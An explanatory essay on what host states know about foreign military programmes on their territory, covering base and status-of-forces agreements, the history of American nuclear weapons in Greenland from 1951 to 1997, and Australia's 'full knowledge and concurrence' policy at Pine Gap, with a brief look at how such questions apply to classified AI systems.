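# Secret Military Programmes on Foreign Territory: What Host States Know and How They Could Check, from Cold War Bases to Advanced AI

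## Foreign bases and what a host state is entitled to ask

A foreign military base is a site on one state's territory that another state's armed forces use for their own work. Intelligence agencies run sites abroad as well, sometimes inside a military base and sometimes in an ordinary office building. The state that holds the territory is the host state, and the state whose forces or agencies do the work is the sending state. (The 1951 NATO treaty on visiting troops, in the German Bundestag's copy, has "receiving State" for the host.)

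The United States has by far the largest network of such sites, so most of the public evidence concerns it. *U.S. Overseas Basing* (Nicastro and Tilghman, 2024), a study for the US Congress, counts 128 American sites in at least 51 countries. It draws on budget papers, official statements and news reports, and leaves out the Pentagon's complete inventory, which is secret. US forces operated without the host's consent in only two of the places it covers, Syria and Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. A secret programme abroad therefore usually operates on a site that the host government agreed to, with the activity there kept secret.

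A host government therefore needs to know how it could find out what a foreign programme on its soil is doing, and what terms it could secure in advance, while the sending state still needs its signature. Denmark faced both questions over American nuclear weapons in Greenland, and Australia's stated policy of "full knowledge and concurrence" is meant to answer them. They are harder to answer when the programme is a classified AI system, which may look from outside like any other room of computers.

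### How foreign forces come to be there

Most American bases rest on an agreement between two governments, usually one that the US president can conclude without a Senate vote. Japan is a partial exception because a full treaty of 1960 grants the United States the use of "facilities and areas", while a separate agreement sets the terms. Leases are the older form. The US Navy's first sites abroad were coaling stations leased in Mexico, Samoa and Hawaii between 1869 and 1887. Guantánamo Bay is still leased, although Cuba's government regards the American presence there as a breach of its sovereignty. This suggests that a host state can do little to remove a foreign force that refuses to leave.

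Under newer agreements, host states often charge no rent. Finland's defence agreement with the United States, in force since September 2024, is an example. Its text is in *Statsrådets förordning om avtalet mellan Republiken Finlands regering och Amerikas förenta staters* (2024), published in Finlands författningssamling, the Swedish-language edition of the country's statute book. An annex lists the places that US forces may use free of charge. Both countries' forces share those places by default, but the two defence ministries can set aside portions for American use alone, and Finland can reserve portions for itself. A single site may therefore contain both a shared facility, where both states' people work, and an exclusive-use area, where only the sending state's people do.

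A sending state can also have an agency, or a company working for it, rent a floor of a commercial building or a locked cage in a data centre. The contract is with the landlord, and the host government need not be a party to it. The government may have only the traces that any business leaves, such as a company registration or an electricity contract. Base agreements may not cover this arrangement. The Finnish agreement covers American contractors who work under a Pentagon contract on activities within its scope, so a company that rented space for a civilian intelligence agency would seem to fall outside it.

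### What the host keeps, and who may go in

On paper, the host state gives up very little. Under the Finnish agreement, US forces must respect Finland's sovereignty, its laws and its international obligations, "including with regard to the stockpiling of certain types of weapons". Any building they construct becomes Finnish property on completion, though they can use it until they no longer need it.

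Nicastro and Tilghman write that American "operational control" of a site may include control over who enters and leaves, ownership or lease of the property, the right to start building work, and exemption of the area from the host's jurisdiction. Even when the host owns a building, its officials may have to ask permission to enter.

Status-of-forces agreements govern much of this. They are treaties or lesser agreements that set the legal position of foreign troops in a host state. The Congressional Research Service's *Status of Forces Agreement (SOFA)*, a 2012 guide for the US Congress, reported that the United States was then party to more than 100. One with Bangladesh, for a single exercise in 1998, is a page long, while the arrangements with Germany run to over 200 pages. The most common subject is criminal jurisdiction, meaning which state tries a soldier who breaks the law. The agreements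 also cover matters like taxes, uniforms and radio frequencies. They do not generally authorise particular missions, so an official who reads one will learn little about what the foreign forces are doing.

One exception is the 2008 security agreement between the United States and Iraq, which required Iraqi approval for American military operations and a joint committee to coordinate them. A companion political agreement ruled out using Iraqi territory to attack other countries. The Congressional Research Service treats the rules on combat operations as unusual for an agreement of this kind, but American negotiators accepted them, which suggests that other host states could ask for similar rules.

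Japan and Germany have very different terms for entry to foreign bases. The 1960 agreement with Japan, in the United Nations Treaty Series, lets the United States take "all the measures necessary" to run and safeguard its areas. *Procedures for Authorizing Visits to SOFA Article II Facilities and Areas*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains how visits work. A member of the Diet, Japan's parliament, normally applies through the ministry at least 14 days ahead, in a group of no more than 20. The US forces then approve or refuse the request at least three days before the visit. If a member needs urgent access for official duties, the US side promises "all due consideration", provided that the visit does not interrupt operations or weaken the base's protection. Base commanders will discuss their mission with visitors but not questions between the two governments.

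German officials are in a stronger position. The *NATO SOFA Supplementary Agreement*, which Germany and six allies last revised in 1993, also lets a foreign force take all necessary measures inside its exclusive-use premises. But German law applies there, except to the force's internal affairs and other matters with no foreseeable effect on outsiders. Federal, state and local officials may enter after giving notice, or immediately in an emergency. The two sides must cooperate on matters including fire safety, drainage, soil contamination, electricity supply and telecommunications. The force must also send its building programmes to the German authorities, who normally carry out the work.

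All of that yields a good deal of information about the physical plant, but access is always subject to military security, including "the inviolability of classified areas, equipment and documents". A fire inspector can therefore get onto the base and still be kept out of its classified areas. Similarly, the building rules let a force use its own people or contractors for works that need special security measures, after consulting the Germans. If the two sides disagree about access, the question goes to higher authorities on each side, and the access clause itself provides for no outside judge.

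Finland's agreement has less about inspection and more about advance notice. US forces must tell the Finnish Defence Forces beforehand what types and quantities of equipment they plan to store in the country and when it will arrive. After that, the Americans alone control access to it. They also control entry to their exclusive-use areas, and their security powers extend slightly beyond those areas. High North News, which covers Arctic affairs, reported that American personnel may exercise authority over Finnish citizens in the immediate vicinity. It also cited a warning from Norway's Judge Advocate General, a senior military lawyer, that people can disagree about what counts as a "proportionate" measure.

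### Presence, purpose and use

A host state may know that a programme is on its territory without knowing its purpose, and may know its purpose without knowing how the sending state is using it today. Asking only whether the host knows about the programme misses these differences.

Suppose a government lets an ally build a radar on a headland to track satellites and debris. Ministers approve the site, see the dome and receive an honest briefing. Five years later, the ally's engineers start sending the same data to a system that aims missiles as well. The dome, the staff and the power bill stay the same. The ministers still know that the radar is there, but their knowledge of its purpose is now out of date, and they never knew how it was used on any particular night. Yet if the data helps a missile kill someone, the host's territory will have been used in an attack that nobody in its government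 approved, and the ally's enemies will have a new reason to target the headland.

The evidence a host would need depends on whether it wants to establish an installation's presence, purpose or use. Anyone who can see the headland can confirm that the installation is there, and that finding stays valid for years. To learn its purpose, the host needs somebody to explain it or hand over documents, and the answer holds only until the sending state changes its plans. Use is the hardest to establish because the host needs something like the system's own records or a trusted person in the control room, and knowing how the system was used in the past is little help in predicting how it will be used next.

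Events of 2026 show governments treating the presence of foreign forces and the use of bases as separate matters. During the American war against Iran, Spain's defence minister told parliament that the government had barred the bases at Rota and Morón from supporting the operations, according to Fox News' *More Key US Allies Block Military Flights As Iran War Rift Widens*. The minister added that this was no wider break with the United States. Evidently it was not, since by August the Americans were enlarging Morón to take more B-52 bombers, as Altman and Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain*.

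US aircraft may use certain Italian bases for logistics, but combat missions need authorisation from the government, which must first go to parliament. AFP's *Italy denied use of base to some US aircraft headed to Mideast* (2026) cites a defence ministry source who said that in March, American aircraft on a combat mission asked to land at Sigonella in Sicily when they were already in the air, and that the ministry refused because there was no time to consult parliament. A senior US official told Fox News that reports of a refusal were false and that Italy was being supportive. The refusal probably happened, since the official gave only a general assurance and the Italian prime minister's office would confirm only that it examines requests case by case.

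Rome and Madrid had control over how bases on their territory were used because a bomber has to cross a country's airspace and land on a runway, and its commanders have to ask permission. Even then, the host depends on a truthful description of the flight, because a transport aircraft carrying spare parts to a combat unit looks much like one on a routine supply run. In the invented case, the engineers could redirect the radar data without asking anyone's permission.

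### Who may share a secret

Classification is an official decision that certain information needs protection from unauthorised disclosure, together with a marking that shows how much protection it needs. Under the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information*, which NATO's members signed in 1997, objects such as machinery, weapons and computer storage media can also be classified. Officials need a security clearance, a finding that they are trustworthy, to see anything classified "confidential" or above.

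The state or agency that produced a secret, called its originator, normally keeps control of it after sharing it. Intelligence services call this the third-party rule, or originator control. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a study of oversight in the European Union, describes it as the dominant principle of international cooperation, under which an agency that receives foreign intelligence may not pass it to a third party or use it for a purpose other than the agreed one. The originator can waive these restrictions.

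A defence minister who accepts a confidential briefing about a base may be unable to repeat it to parliament or a court if the sending state regards those bodies as third parties. The host state then knows in a sense, but the people who could act on the information do not have it. The NATO agreement protects secrets that members have chosen to share through NATO or in support of its programmes, but it does not entitle an ally to a briefing.

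The Pentagon may not release classified information to a foreign government without explicit authorisation, as the head of its Missile Defense Agency told Congress in an exchange reproduced in Aftergood's *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (2017). The agency that originated a secret can also mark it so that no other US agency may pass it abroad without asking first, under the regulation *Foreign disclosure of classified information* in the eCFR, the online text of US federal rules. An American base commander may therefore lack the authority to share classified information with the host state, even if they want to.

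Classification rules allow exceptions. Between 2007 and 2011 the US Missile Defense Agency sought and received permission three times to disclose classified information about missile tests to Russia, which was not an ally. The permission covered only oral and visual disclosure in controlled conditions, and Russian representatives attended two of the tests. If that was possible with Russia, a sending state cannot easily claim that classification prevents it from showing the host government anything. The arms-control treaties that provide for inspection have gone much further.

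### The vocabulary of an AI programme

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a satellite image, into an output. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and set the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the outputs. Training a leading model can use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

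Running a model means using its finished weights to produce output. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, although an agency that runs many copies at once may need many chips. The weights are a computer file, which a person can carry on a few storage drives or send across a border by cable. Anyone who has the weights, the software and suitable chips can run the model.

A data centre is a building that houses many computers and supplies the electricity and cooling they need. Its processing capacity is usually called compute, and a workload is whatever a set of chips is doing at a given time. The operator can change the workload without changing the building, much as the engineers in the invented case changed the radar's purpose without altering the dome.

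Existing base agreements cover chips and model weights unevenly. In Finland, the duty to give advance notice applies to "defense equipment, supplies, and materiel" that US forces store in the country, which would presumably include chips shipped to a base for storage. The agreement has a separate term, "official U.S. information", for information that the United States owns or controls, even when a contractor holds it. Model weights would seem to fall under this second term, which the notice clause does not mention. On that reading, Finnish officers would be told about the hardware before it arrived, but would not have to be told about a model loaded onto it later.

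## What it means for a state to know: Greenland, 1951 to 1997

A government consists of many people, and "Denmark knew" can be true of only one of them. An official may hear something from an ambassador and keep it out of the files. A prime minister may know and not tell the cabinet, or ministers may tell a parliamentary committee in confidence while voters hear the opposite. The American nuclear weapons in Greenland are a good case for studying who knew what, because historians have read a large share of both governments' papers.

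A host government that has had no official word of a programme from its ally may be ignorant, may have chosen ignorance, or may have tacitly consented. It is ignorant if nobody in it knows about the programme or has good reason to suspect it. It has chosen ignorance if somebody in authority has reason to suspect, could ask, and decides not to. It has tacitly consented if somebody in authority knows what the ally proposes, has the power to object, and stays silent when the ally can fairly take silence for a yes. The difference matters when the secret comes out, because an ignorant government can complain that its ally withheld the information, while one that tacitly consented can mostly complain about its own former leaders.

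### The 1951 agreement

US forces came to Greenland during the Second World War, after Denmark's envoy in Washington signed a defence agreement on his own authority while Germany occupied his country. *Negotiating the 1951 Greenland Defense Agreement* (Petersen, 1998) describes how the two governments replaced that agreement. In December 1950 the United States had decided to build a large air base at Thule, in north-west Greenland, for bombers that could attack the Soviet Union across the Arctic. Talks opened in Copenhagen on 27 March 1951, and the two governments signed the new agreement a month later.

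The Danes wanted a joint defence of Greenland under a Danish commander. Their chief negotiator complained that the first American draft gave the impression "that we have practically sold Greenland to the United States". Their chief military negotiator argued that the Danish commander had "to know his troops in an emergency", and claimed jurisdiction over the US forces at Thule. His American counterpart answered that no such officer would have "the power to immobilize the strategic air force". Denmark won a clause describing the arrangement as American assistance to Denmark, but the commander's role stayed vague.

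This was probably Denmark's best chance to secure a standing right to know what happened at Thule. The Americans needed Denmark's signature, wanted to start building as soon as the climate allowed, and had a budget deadline of 1 May. But Denmark depended on American protection, and US forces were already in Greenland.

The agreement, which does not mention nuclear weapons, let the United States store supplies in its defence areas and bring materials into Greenland without inspection. Outside those areas, US forces had to ask the Danish Foreign Ministry for permission each time, as Nielsen and Nielsen explain in *Inddæmning og tilbagerulning*, a study of Danish press control in Greenland. Denmark posted liaison officers to the main bases, with a scientific adviser at Thule, to check that the Americans kept to what it had approved. By the late 1950s the advisers were complaining that they could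 not keep up. Unless they came across something illegal, the Danish authorities chose to trust the Americans, and there was normally no independent body to check.

American officials thought they were in a very comfortable position in Greenland. Kerrigan (1959), in *Addendum to Briefing Notes on Greenland*, advised a State Department colleague that trying to buy the island could endanger the US presence and would hardly improve it, "since we are permitted to do almost anything, literally, that we want to". The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, included the memo in *The United States and Greenland* (2025), a collection it posted in two parts, in June and October.

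Only a small circle of diplomats and officials on each side handled these dealings, at least until 1963, and the Danish government worked to keep the circle small. A 1952 arrangement required texts about American military activity in Greenland to go to the Danish embassy in Washington before publication. For about three years from 1960, foreign journalists also had to agree to submit their copy and photographs for Danish review before they could enter. Danish officials feared that readers would think the Americans had taken over parts of the island. Greenlanders had even less say than other Danish citizens. They took no part in the 1951 negotiations, as Roos notes in an article for History.com.

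### Hansen's reply

In February 1957 the United States offered Denmark two types of missile, Nike and Honest John, as part of a NATO programme to give all members nuclear-capable weapons. The offer forced the Danish government to decide on a nuclear policy, according to the study *Den størst mulige fleksibilitet. Dansk atomvåbenpolitik 1956-1960*. The government decided to refuse nuclear weapons under present conditions, which left it room to change its mind.

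American planners wanted to store nuclear weapons at Thule and believed that the 1951 agreement already allowed it, but they disagreed about whether to raise the matter in Copenhagen. *No nuclear arms on Danish soil*, a page on the Danish peace site fred.dk, quotes an internal American comment that the Danish government might "rather not know officially", and that it would be better to go ahead without giving it a chance to object. The US ambassador, Val Peterson, thought that good relations put the Americans under a "moral obligation to be frank and open" with the prime minister, and his view prevailed.

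The fullest American account of what followed is the State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, drawn up in 1968. On 13 November 1957 the ambassador went to see H.C. Hansen, who was both prime minister and foreign minister, to find out whether Denmark wished to be informed before nuclear weapons arrived. Hansen asked for a few days to think. On 18 November he handed over a note, dated two days earlier, which he described as informal, personal and highly secret. There were to be only two copies, one for each side, and no publicity then or later.

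The text survives as Hansen (1957), *H.C. Hansen-notatet til USA's ambassadør Val Peterson, 16. november 1957*. Hansen wrote that the ambassador had mentioned the possible storage of "munition of a special kind". He described, without disputing, the American view that the 1951 agreement covered the matter. He noted that the ambassador had submitted no concrete plan and had not asked what the Danish government thought. He concluded that the remarks did not "give rise to any comments from my side".

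This can be read as something less than consent. The ambassador spoke only of possible storage, and Prime Minister Hansen, who pointed out that he had seen no plan, may have expected to see one later. He may also not have been asked directly. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Denmark FOIA Documents*, the ambassador avoided asking outright even whether Denmark wanted to be told, which spared Hansen from having to refuse.

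Tacit consent is still the better reading. Hansen knew what the special munitions were, had several days to consider, and held the two offices from which an objection would have come. The strongest evidence is his insistence on secrecy, since he would hardly have needed to limit the paper to one copy for each side if he thought he had agreed to nothing. The US government took the note as a go-ahead, and the following month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thanked Hansen for his "helpful arrangements" in Greenland.

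He also chose not to know the details. The ambassador was there to find out whether he wanted notice before any weapons came, and he did not ask for it. The State Department's account, parts of which are still secret, mentions no later message telling him that the weapons had arrived.

Hansen kept his consent secret from the rest of the government and from parliament's Foreign Policy Committee, according to the introduction to his note on danmarkshistorien.dk, a Danish history site. In December 1957, weeks after writing the note, he told a NATO meeting that Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on its soil. The chief of the Danish armed forces later assured American diplomats that this statement had only ever applied to European Denmark. If so, Hansen did not contradict himself, but his listeners could not have guessed that he was excluding Greenland.

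### The weapons and the flights

The first nuclear weapons reached Thule in February 1958. Kristensen pieced the deployments together in *Secrecy On A Sliding Scale* from Air Force records and from what the US government told Denmark in 1995. Four bombs came first, along with 15 "non-nuclear components", which he identifies as bombs without their nuclear capsules. They stayed for about eight months. From December 1959 until the summer of 1965, the Americans kept 48 nuclear warheads at Thule for Nike Hercules air-defence missiles. They also kept an unknown number of nuclear-armed Falcon missiles there for fighter aircraft.

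The Sri Lanka Guardian's *Greenland's Nuclear Secret* (2025), a press report on the June posting, lists the four bombs as two Mark 6s and two Mark 36s, while Kristensen lists all four as Mark 36s, a type with a yield of up to ten megatons. Kristensen's list is safer to rely on because it draws on the Strategic Air Command's history for 1958 as well as the American letter.

Hansen alone had consented in principle to the storage of these weapons, and he died in 1960, before most of the Nike deployment. There is no sign that he or anyone else in Copenhagen learned how many weapons there were, or when they arrived or left.

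The flights were harder to overlook. From 1961 the United States kept up to a dozen nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. One route crossed Greenland, with at least two overflights a day. Another mission kept a bomber circling above Thule to watch the early-warning radar there. Kristensen estimates that between four and eight nuclear bombs were over Greenland almost continuously until January 1968. The Air Force held that its understandings with Denmark did not restrict such flights.

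Kristensen writes that nobody told the Danish government about the armed flights, although it knew that B-52s often flew over. After the crash, Denmark's ambassador in Washington said that a thousand Danes at Thule had seen the planes, according to a U.S. State Department record of the conversation. The government also knew that nuclear-armed B-52s had made emergency landings at Thule, but it did not count these as breaches of its policy because they were emergencies. A bomber that makes an emergency landing must have been flying nearby, so the landings gave the government good reason to ask about the routes.

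At least one senior official came close to asking. In January 1964 a B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons crashed in Maryland. A few weeks later Eske Brun, the under secretary for Greenland, talked with the US ambassador about the difficult questions that would follow in the Danish parliament if the same thing happened near Thule. The ambassador suggested the government could say that American activities had been worked out in full cooperation with Denmark and accorded with its policies. According to the US State Department's record, Brun did not object or pursue the matter further. That April, parliament heard that Denmark's nuclear policy included Greenland.

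Brun's ignorance looks chosen. He understood the danger well enough to discuss what to say after an accident, but he let the conversation end without asking whether armed bombers were flying over Greenland. Still, he was not a minister, and it would be a stretch to say that he consented to anything on Denmark's behalf. The Sri Lanka Guardian goes further, saying that Danish officials knew of the overflights and mostly chose to ignore them. That is certainly true of the aircraft, but it is less clear whether ministers knew about the bombs on board. Members of parliament who believed the April statement were simply ignorant.

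### Camp Century and Project Iceworm

The US Army built Camp Century, a research camp powered by a small nuclear reactor, inside the ice sheet about 200 kilometres east of Thule. The camp lay outside the defence areas, so the Americans needed Danish permission. Denmark knew about the camp and its reactor. It did not know that the camp could serve as a trial for Project Iceworm, in which Army planners wanted to put some 600 nuclear missiles under the ice and move them about on rails so that Soviet forces could not target them. Iceworm never became reality, as the Miami Herald noted, and the Army deployed none of the missiles.

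Denmark knew that Camp Century existed and knew part of its purpose, but it did not know about the missile plan. The case that it chose not to know is much weaker here than for the bombers. The evidence of Danish suspicion concerns nuclear accidents around Thule, which Brun had raised. The surviving complaints about research concern the amount of American activity, and officials who trusted the Americans because they lacked the staff to check on them were not necessarily avoiding an answer. A Danish inspector at the camp would have found tunnels, scientists and a reactor, all of which Copenhagen already knew about.

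One could also argue that the Army had nothing to disclose, because military staffs draw up many schemes that their governments never adopt, and no ally could expect to hear about all of them. This argument is weaker when the sending state is already running trials on the host's territory that would help it carry out the scheme. Denmark was deciding whether to permit research, and it might well have decided differently if it had known that the results could lead to hundreds of missiles under the ice.

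### The crash and the secret notes

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 flying the mission above Thule caught fire. The crew bailed out, one of them died, and the bomber hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion. The crash came at a bad time for the Danish government, which faced an election two days later.

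The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash and the papers printed after it show what each side said at the time. The Danish foreign minister announced that the country's nuclear policy covered Greenland and its airspace, and that the government "assumes" there were no armed overflights. Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag said there could be none. The US embassy in Copenhagen urged Washington to stress that the plane had diverted to Thule in an emergency, and both governments let the public believe the plane had come near Greenland only for that reason.

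American officials had expected Danish leaders to know about the "tacit understandings". John Leddy, the assistant secretary of state for Europe, waited several days in the hope that they would learn of them from their own people. On 27 January he called in the Danish ambassador, Torben Rønne, gave him a written summary of the 1957 and 1964 exchanges, and suggested that he pass it only to Krag. Rønne, who had been head of NATO and military affairs at the Danish Foreign Ministry from 1957 to 1962, said he knew the NATO files thoroughly and had never heard of these understandings. Leddy noted that Rønne neither questioned them nor seemed surprised.

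Krag's government replied the next day that these historical observations were "without importance in the prevailing concrete situation". Secretary of State Dean Rusk could accept that if it meant setting the understandings aside, but not if it meant accusing the United States of breaking them. Neither side had much to gain from an argument, since Krag would risk exposing Hansen and Rusk wanted to keep the base.

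The Danes then asked Rusk to approve a public statement that mentioned their contacts with Washington. He objected that this would draw the United States into confirming the statement, contrary to its policy of neither confirming nor denying where its nuclear weapons were, and offered a shorter text. Denmark issued it word for word on 29 January, confirming that no nuclear weapons were stored in Greenland or flown over it. This was true by then, because the last warheads had left Thule in 1965 and the Air Force had taken the weapons off its patrolling bombers the day after the crash. Danes could not have learned from the statement what had happened over the previous ten years.

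The Danish parliament asked in February for "absolute guarantees" that Greenland would stay free of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's draft reply offered to store weapons there only with Danish approval, but merely to consult Denmark about overflights. Denmark secured more in the notes that the two governments exchanged in secret on 31 May, under which the United States would neither store nuclear weapons in Greenland nor fly them over it "without the consent of the Government of Denmark". The text is in Rønne's *Note From the Danish Ambassador (Ronne) to Secretary of State Rusk* (1968).

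The agreement had an exception that was not in its text. Leddy (1968), in *Negotiations with Denmark on Nuclear Overflights and Storage in Greenland*, told a superior that the Danes were "on notice" that armed overflights were possible if a grave and sudden threat left no time to consult. The US side had said this orally on 10 May, and the Danish Foreign Ministry had formally noted it. The White House understood the exception more broadly, and the national security adviser told President Johnson that in an emergency the United States could act unilaterally on storage as well as overflights. The National Security Archive's October 2025 posting likewise describes an agreement that kept Greenland free of nuclear weapons in peacetime but allowed them in during a defence emergency.

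On the day of the exchange, the Danish Foreign Ministry announced that nuclear arms "may not be stocked" in Greenland or flown over it, and that Denmark had assurance of this under international law. The statement, which appears in a second *Editorial Note* from the U.S. State Department, did not mention consent or emergencies. The ministry now knew exactly what it had agreed to, so its consent was express, but members of parliament and voters who relied on the announcement did not know about the agreement.

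Greenlanders were again left out. Rønne had told the US ambassador at a dinner in February that Denmark wanted to avoid reopening the 1951 treaty, partly because Greenlanders would "interject themselves strongly" in any new talks. About 650 people lived in the Thule district, and the crash site, one of their best hunting grounds, was by then a restricted zone.

### When Denmark found out

Accounts give different dates partly because the story came out in stages. In 1993, declassified Air Force records revealed the armed overflights. The Danish government then searched its own files, found the papers on Hansen's exchange, and gave parliament a four-page report in June 1995. In it, the government confirmed the flights, concluded that the United States had acted in good faith, and blamed Hansen for not making Danish policy clear.

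Soon afterwards the Danish foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, met the US defence secretary and assured the press that there had certainly never been nuclear weapons on the ground. Within days the US government wrote to tell him otherwise. The episode shows that a host state can consent to something without knowing whether it happened. Petersen's government had already found the evidence that Hansen had accepted storage at Thule, but it had not known whether the Americans went on to store anything.

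The letter, dated July 1995, gave the numbers and dates of the two deployments. The Americans warned that they would neither confirm nor deny it if it became public, according to Kristensen's *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government Confirms Nuclear Weapons in Greenland*. The Danish government nevertheless disclosed the details in statements during 1995 and 1996. It also commissioned an inquiry from the new Danish Institute of International Affairs, which published its study in 1997, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Sri Lanka Guardian wrongly dates the study to 1996.

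Hansen's note and the weapons at Thule became public in Denmark in 1995. Those disclosures concerned bombs and bombers. The Danish public learned of Iceworm, the missile plan, from the inquiry in 1997.

The inquiry's main conclusion, in Kristensen's summary, was that Danish governments in the 1960s had a public policy of banning nuclear weapons from Greenland and a secret policy of accepting them there. The word "policy" may suggest more organisation than there was. For the years between Hansen's death and the crash, the American record contains little beyond a conversation with one under secretary, and the former head of the NATO desk had apparently never heard of the arrangement. The inquiry's finding still deserves considerable weight, because it had good access to the Danish archives and read far more than the American side of the story. However, it had no special access to American archives,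 and its remit stopped at 1968.

Danish officials were still relying on American papers decades later. In 2008 the BBC reported that one of the four bombs had never been accounted for, and the foreign minister asked for a study of 348 documents that the US Department of Energy had released. In *The Marshal's Baton*, Christensen (2009) noted that no historian had examined them systematically to establish what happened to the bombs, and that deletions in the documents would sometimes force him to guess. He concluded, in the words of his subtitle, that "there is no bomb, there was no bomb".

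### Can a state forget?

Suppose the ambassador had told Hansen about the weapons in private, and Hansen had raised no objection, written nothing, and died in 1960 without telling anyone. Would Denmark still have known about them?

There is a decent argument that a state knows what its prime minister knew, even if he told no colleagues and has since died. A prime minister who is also foreign minister speaks for the country abroad, and a foreign government cannot check whether he has told his colleagues. If his assurances lapsed when he died, no ally could rely on a confidential conversation. States remain bound by treaties after everyone who signed them has died, and it is not obvious why a spoken understanding should be different.

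But that argument is about what Denmark is bound by, not what it knows. Knowledge is useful to a host because somebody can act on it, for example by asking how many weapons there are or by stopping a minister from making a false statement. Once Hansen is dead, nobody in Copenhagen can act on what he knew. The state no longer knows, but its ally may still hold it to what he accepted. This is worse than ordinary ignorance, because the host cannot withdraw consent it does not know it gave.

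Something close to this happened in 1968. A copy of Hansen's note was in a Foreign Ministry file, but the official who should have known about it did not. The American papers do not make clear whether Krag knew. Denmark learned of its own consent from Leddy, whose department had reconstructed it from old telegrams because the Americans had lost their copy of the note. Washington could therefore choose when to remind the Danes and how to describe what Hansen had meant.

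Whose knowledge counts depends on what is being judged. Hansen's knowledge was enough for the United States to claim that it had acted in good faith. But for Denmark to look after its own interests, the people who knew had to be able to refuse, both then and later, which means at least the cabinet and the officials who would serve its successors. If the government has promised voters the opposite, they need to know too. The notes of May 1968 were secret, so they failed the standard for voters, but they met the one for the cabinet and officials. The two governments had made them an integral part of the 1951 agreement, so a later Danish minister who asked the ministry for the agreement and everything attached to it should have received them.

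## Notification, consultation and agreement

From May 1968 the United States needed Denmark's consent to bring nuclear weapons into Greenland. Few host states have such a strong right over what foreign forces do on their territory. More often, the sending state only has to notify or consult the host.

A duty of notification requires the sending state to tell the host what it is doing or plans to do, but the host's reply has no legal effect. A duty of consultation requires the sending state to ask for the host's view before it decides, but it may then go ahead even if the host objects. A duty to obtain concurrence, or agreement, requires the sending state to wait until the host says yes.

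These duties can fail in different ways. A notice can be too vague to be useful. "Communications equipment" could mean a telephone exchange or a station for steering armed drones. A consultation can be a formality, held after the sending state has decided to go ahead and hired contractors. An agreement can come from a minister who does not understand what the programme does. This may leave the host worse off than a vague notice would, because the sending state can then say that the host approved.

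The three levels rank hosts by power, not knowledge. Finland can only demand notice of stored equipment, but it learns the types and quantities. A government that can veto "research activities" has more power but may well know less. It also matters who receives the information, how early, and whether silence counts as consent, as it did when Prime Minister Hansen made no comment in 1957.

### Full knowledge and concurrence at Pine Gap

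Pine Gap is a satellite surveillance base near Alice Springs, in central Australia. The Australian government agreed to it in December 1966, when the official story was that it would do space research. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the United States put its major bases on nuclear alert. Nobody told Prime Minister Gough Whitlam that Pine Gap was among them, and he found out later. The journalist Peter Cronau recounts this in *The Myth of a 'Joint' Pine Gap*, a critical article published by Declassified Australia in July 2026.

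Australia's answer to this kind of surprise is a policy called "full knowledge and concurrence", which Bob Hawke's government designed in the 1980s. Defence ministers restate it in parliament every few years, as Richard Marles did in 2023. The Canberra Times reported his definitions from an advance text. Full knowledge means that Australia has a full and detailed understanding of any capability or activity that uses the facility. Concurrence means that Australia approves the presence of a capability "in support of mutually-agreed goals", but not necessarily each activity or task.

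Marles said the policy protected Australia's right to "know, understand and agree to" foreign military and intelligence activities conducted "in, from, or through Australia". The second phrase makes the policy broader than most base agreements, because it seems to cover data that merely passes through an Australian facility, as well as people and buildings.

The policy has changed little in ten years. A comparison of Stephen Smith's statement of June 2013 with Christopher Pyne's of February 2019, published in The Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian defence think tank, found the same language on how the policy works in practice. Pyne went further than his predecessors in one respect, by explaining how the policy deals with "any new purpose for any activity, or a significant change to an existing purpose". Under a rule like that, the ally in the invented radar case would have had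 to go back to the host's ministers.

### Australians inside the facility

Australia's claim to full knowledge rests mostly on its staff at Pine Gap. The head of the facility is always an American, and since 1988 the deputy has been an Australian, usually a senior defence or intelligence official. Australians also serve as deputy chief of operations and chief of intelligence operations, and some run shifts as mission directors and team leaders. Cameron Ashe, a former deputy head, has said he shared responsibility with the American chief for everything the facility did, and for making sure Australia had full knowledge and concurrence.

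Marles told parliament that half the staff were Australian. Cronau thinks this is badly misleading. The last official figure for the whole workforce was 800, in June 2015. Desmond Ball, Bill Robinson and Richard Tanter, who studied the base for the Nautilus Institute, estimated that about 100 of the roughly 400 Australians worked for the Australian government. About half of those 100 were police officers guarding the site, which left some 50 in operations or analysis. Most of the other Australians worked for contractors, and many cooked, cleaned or maintained the buildings.

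Cronau points out that 50 people are only one in eight of the Australian staff. But most of the Americans are contractors too, so it is fairer to compare the 50 with the 180 or so people of both nationalities who do the intelligence work. On these figures, which are about ten years old, Australian officials make up a little over a quarter of that group. That is probably still enough for Australia to know what the base collects, because a mission director has to know what their shift is working on.

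Cronau's point about control is stronger. Australians can submit requests for intelligence and help plan its collection, but most requests come from Washington and American military commands. Australia does not control the satellites, the collection software or the networks that carry the results. David Rosenberg, an American who worked at the base for 18 years, said that the teams were closely integrated and that American agencies heavily shaped their priorities. An Australian on the operations floor can therefore see what the base collects but may not know how an American commander later uses it.

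Cronau also emphasises a secret US National Security Agency document, leaked by Edward Snowden, which states that Pine Gap will not operate for any purpose without the "Full Knowledge and Compliance" of the Australian government. He takes "compliance" to mean that the Americans expect Australia to obey, but this reading depends on a single word that may be a clerical error. The sentence is more interesting as evidence that an American agency recorded the Australian condition in its own secret papers, where it had no need to impress the Australian public.

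### Does agreement to a purpose cover every use?

Australia's ministers say openly that they approve categories of activity and not necessarily each task. The declared categories include counter-terrorism, checking compliance with arms-control agreements, and early warning of ballistic missiles. Cronau writes that Pine Gap has also helped the United States find targets and direct weapons in Afghanistan, Ukraine and Gaza. The government does not discuss operations, so Australians cannot learn from it whether he is right. In 2019 Pyne acknowledged that the facilities produced intelligence on terrorism but would not comment on whether Pine Gap contributed to American counter-terrorism operations.

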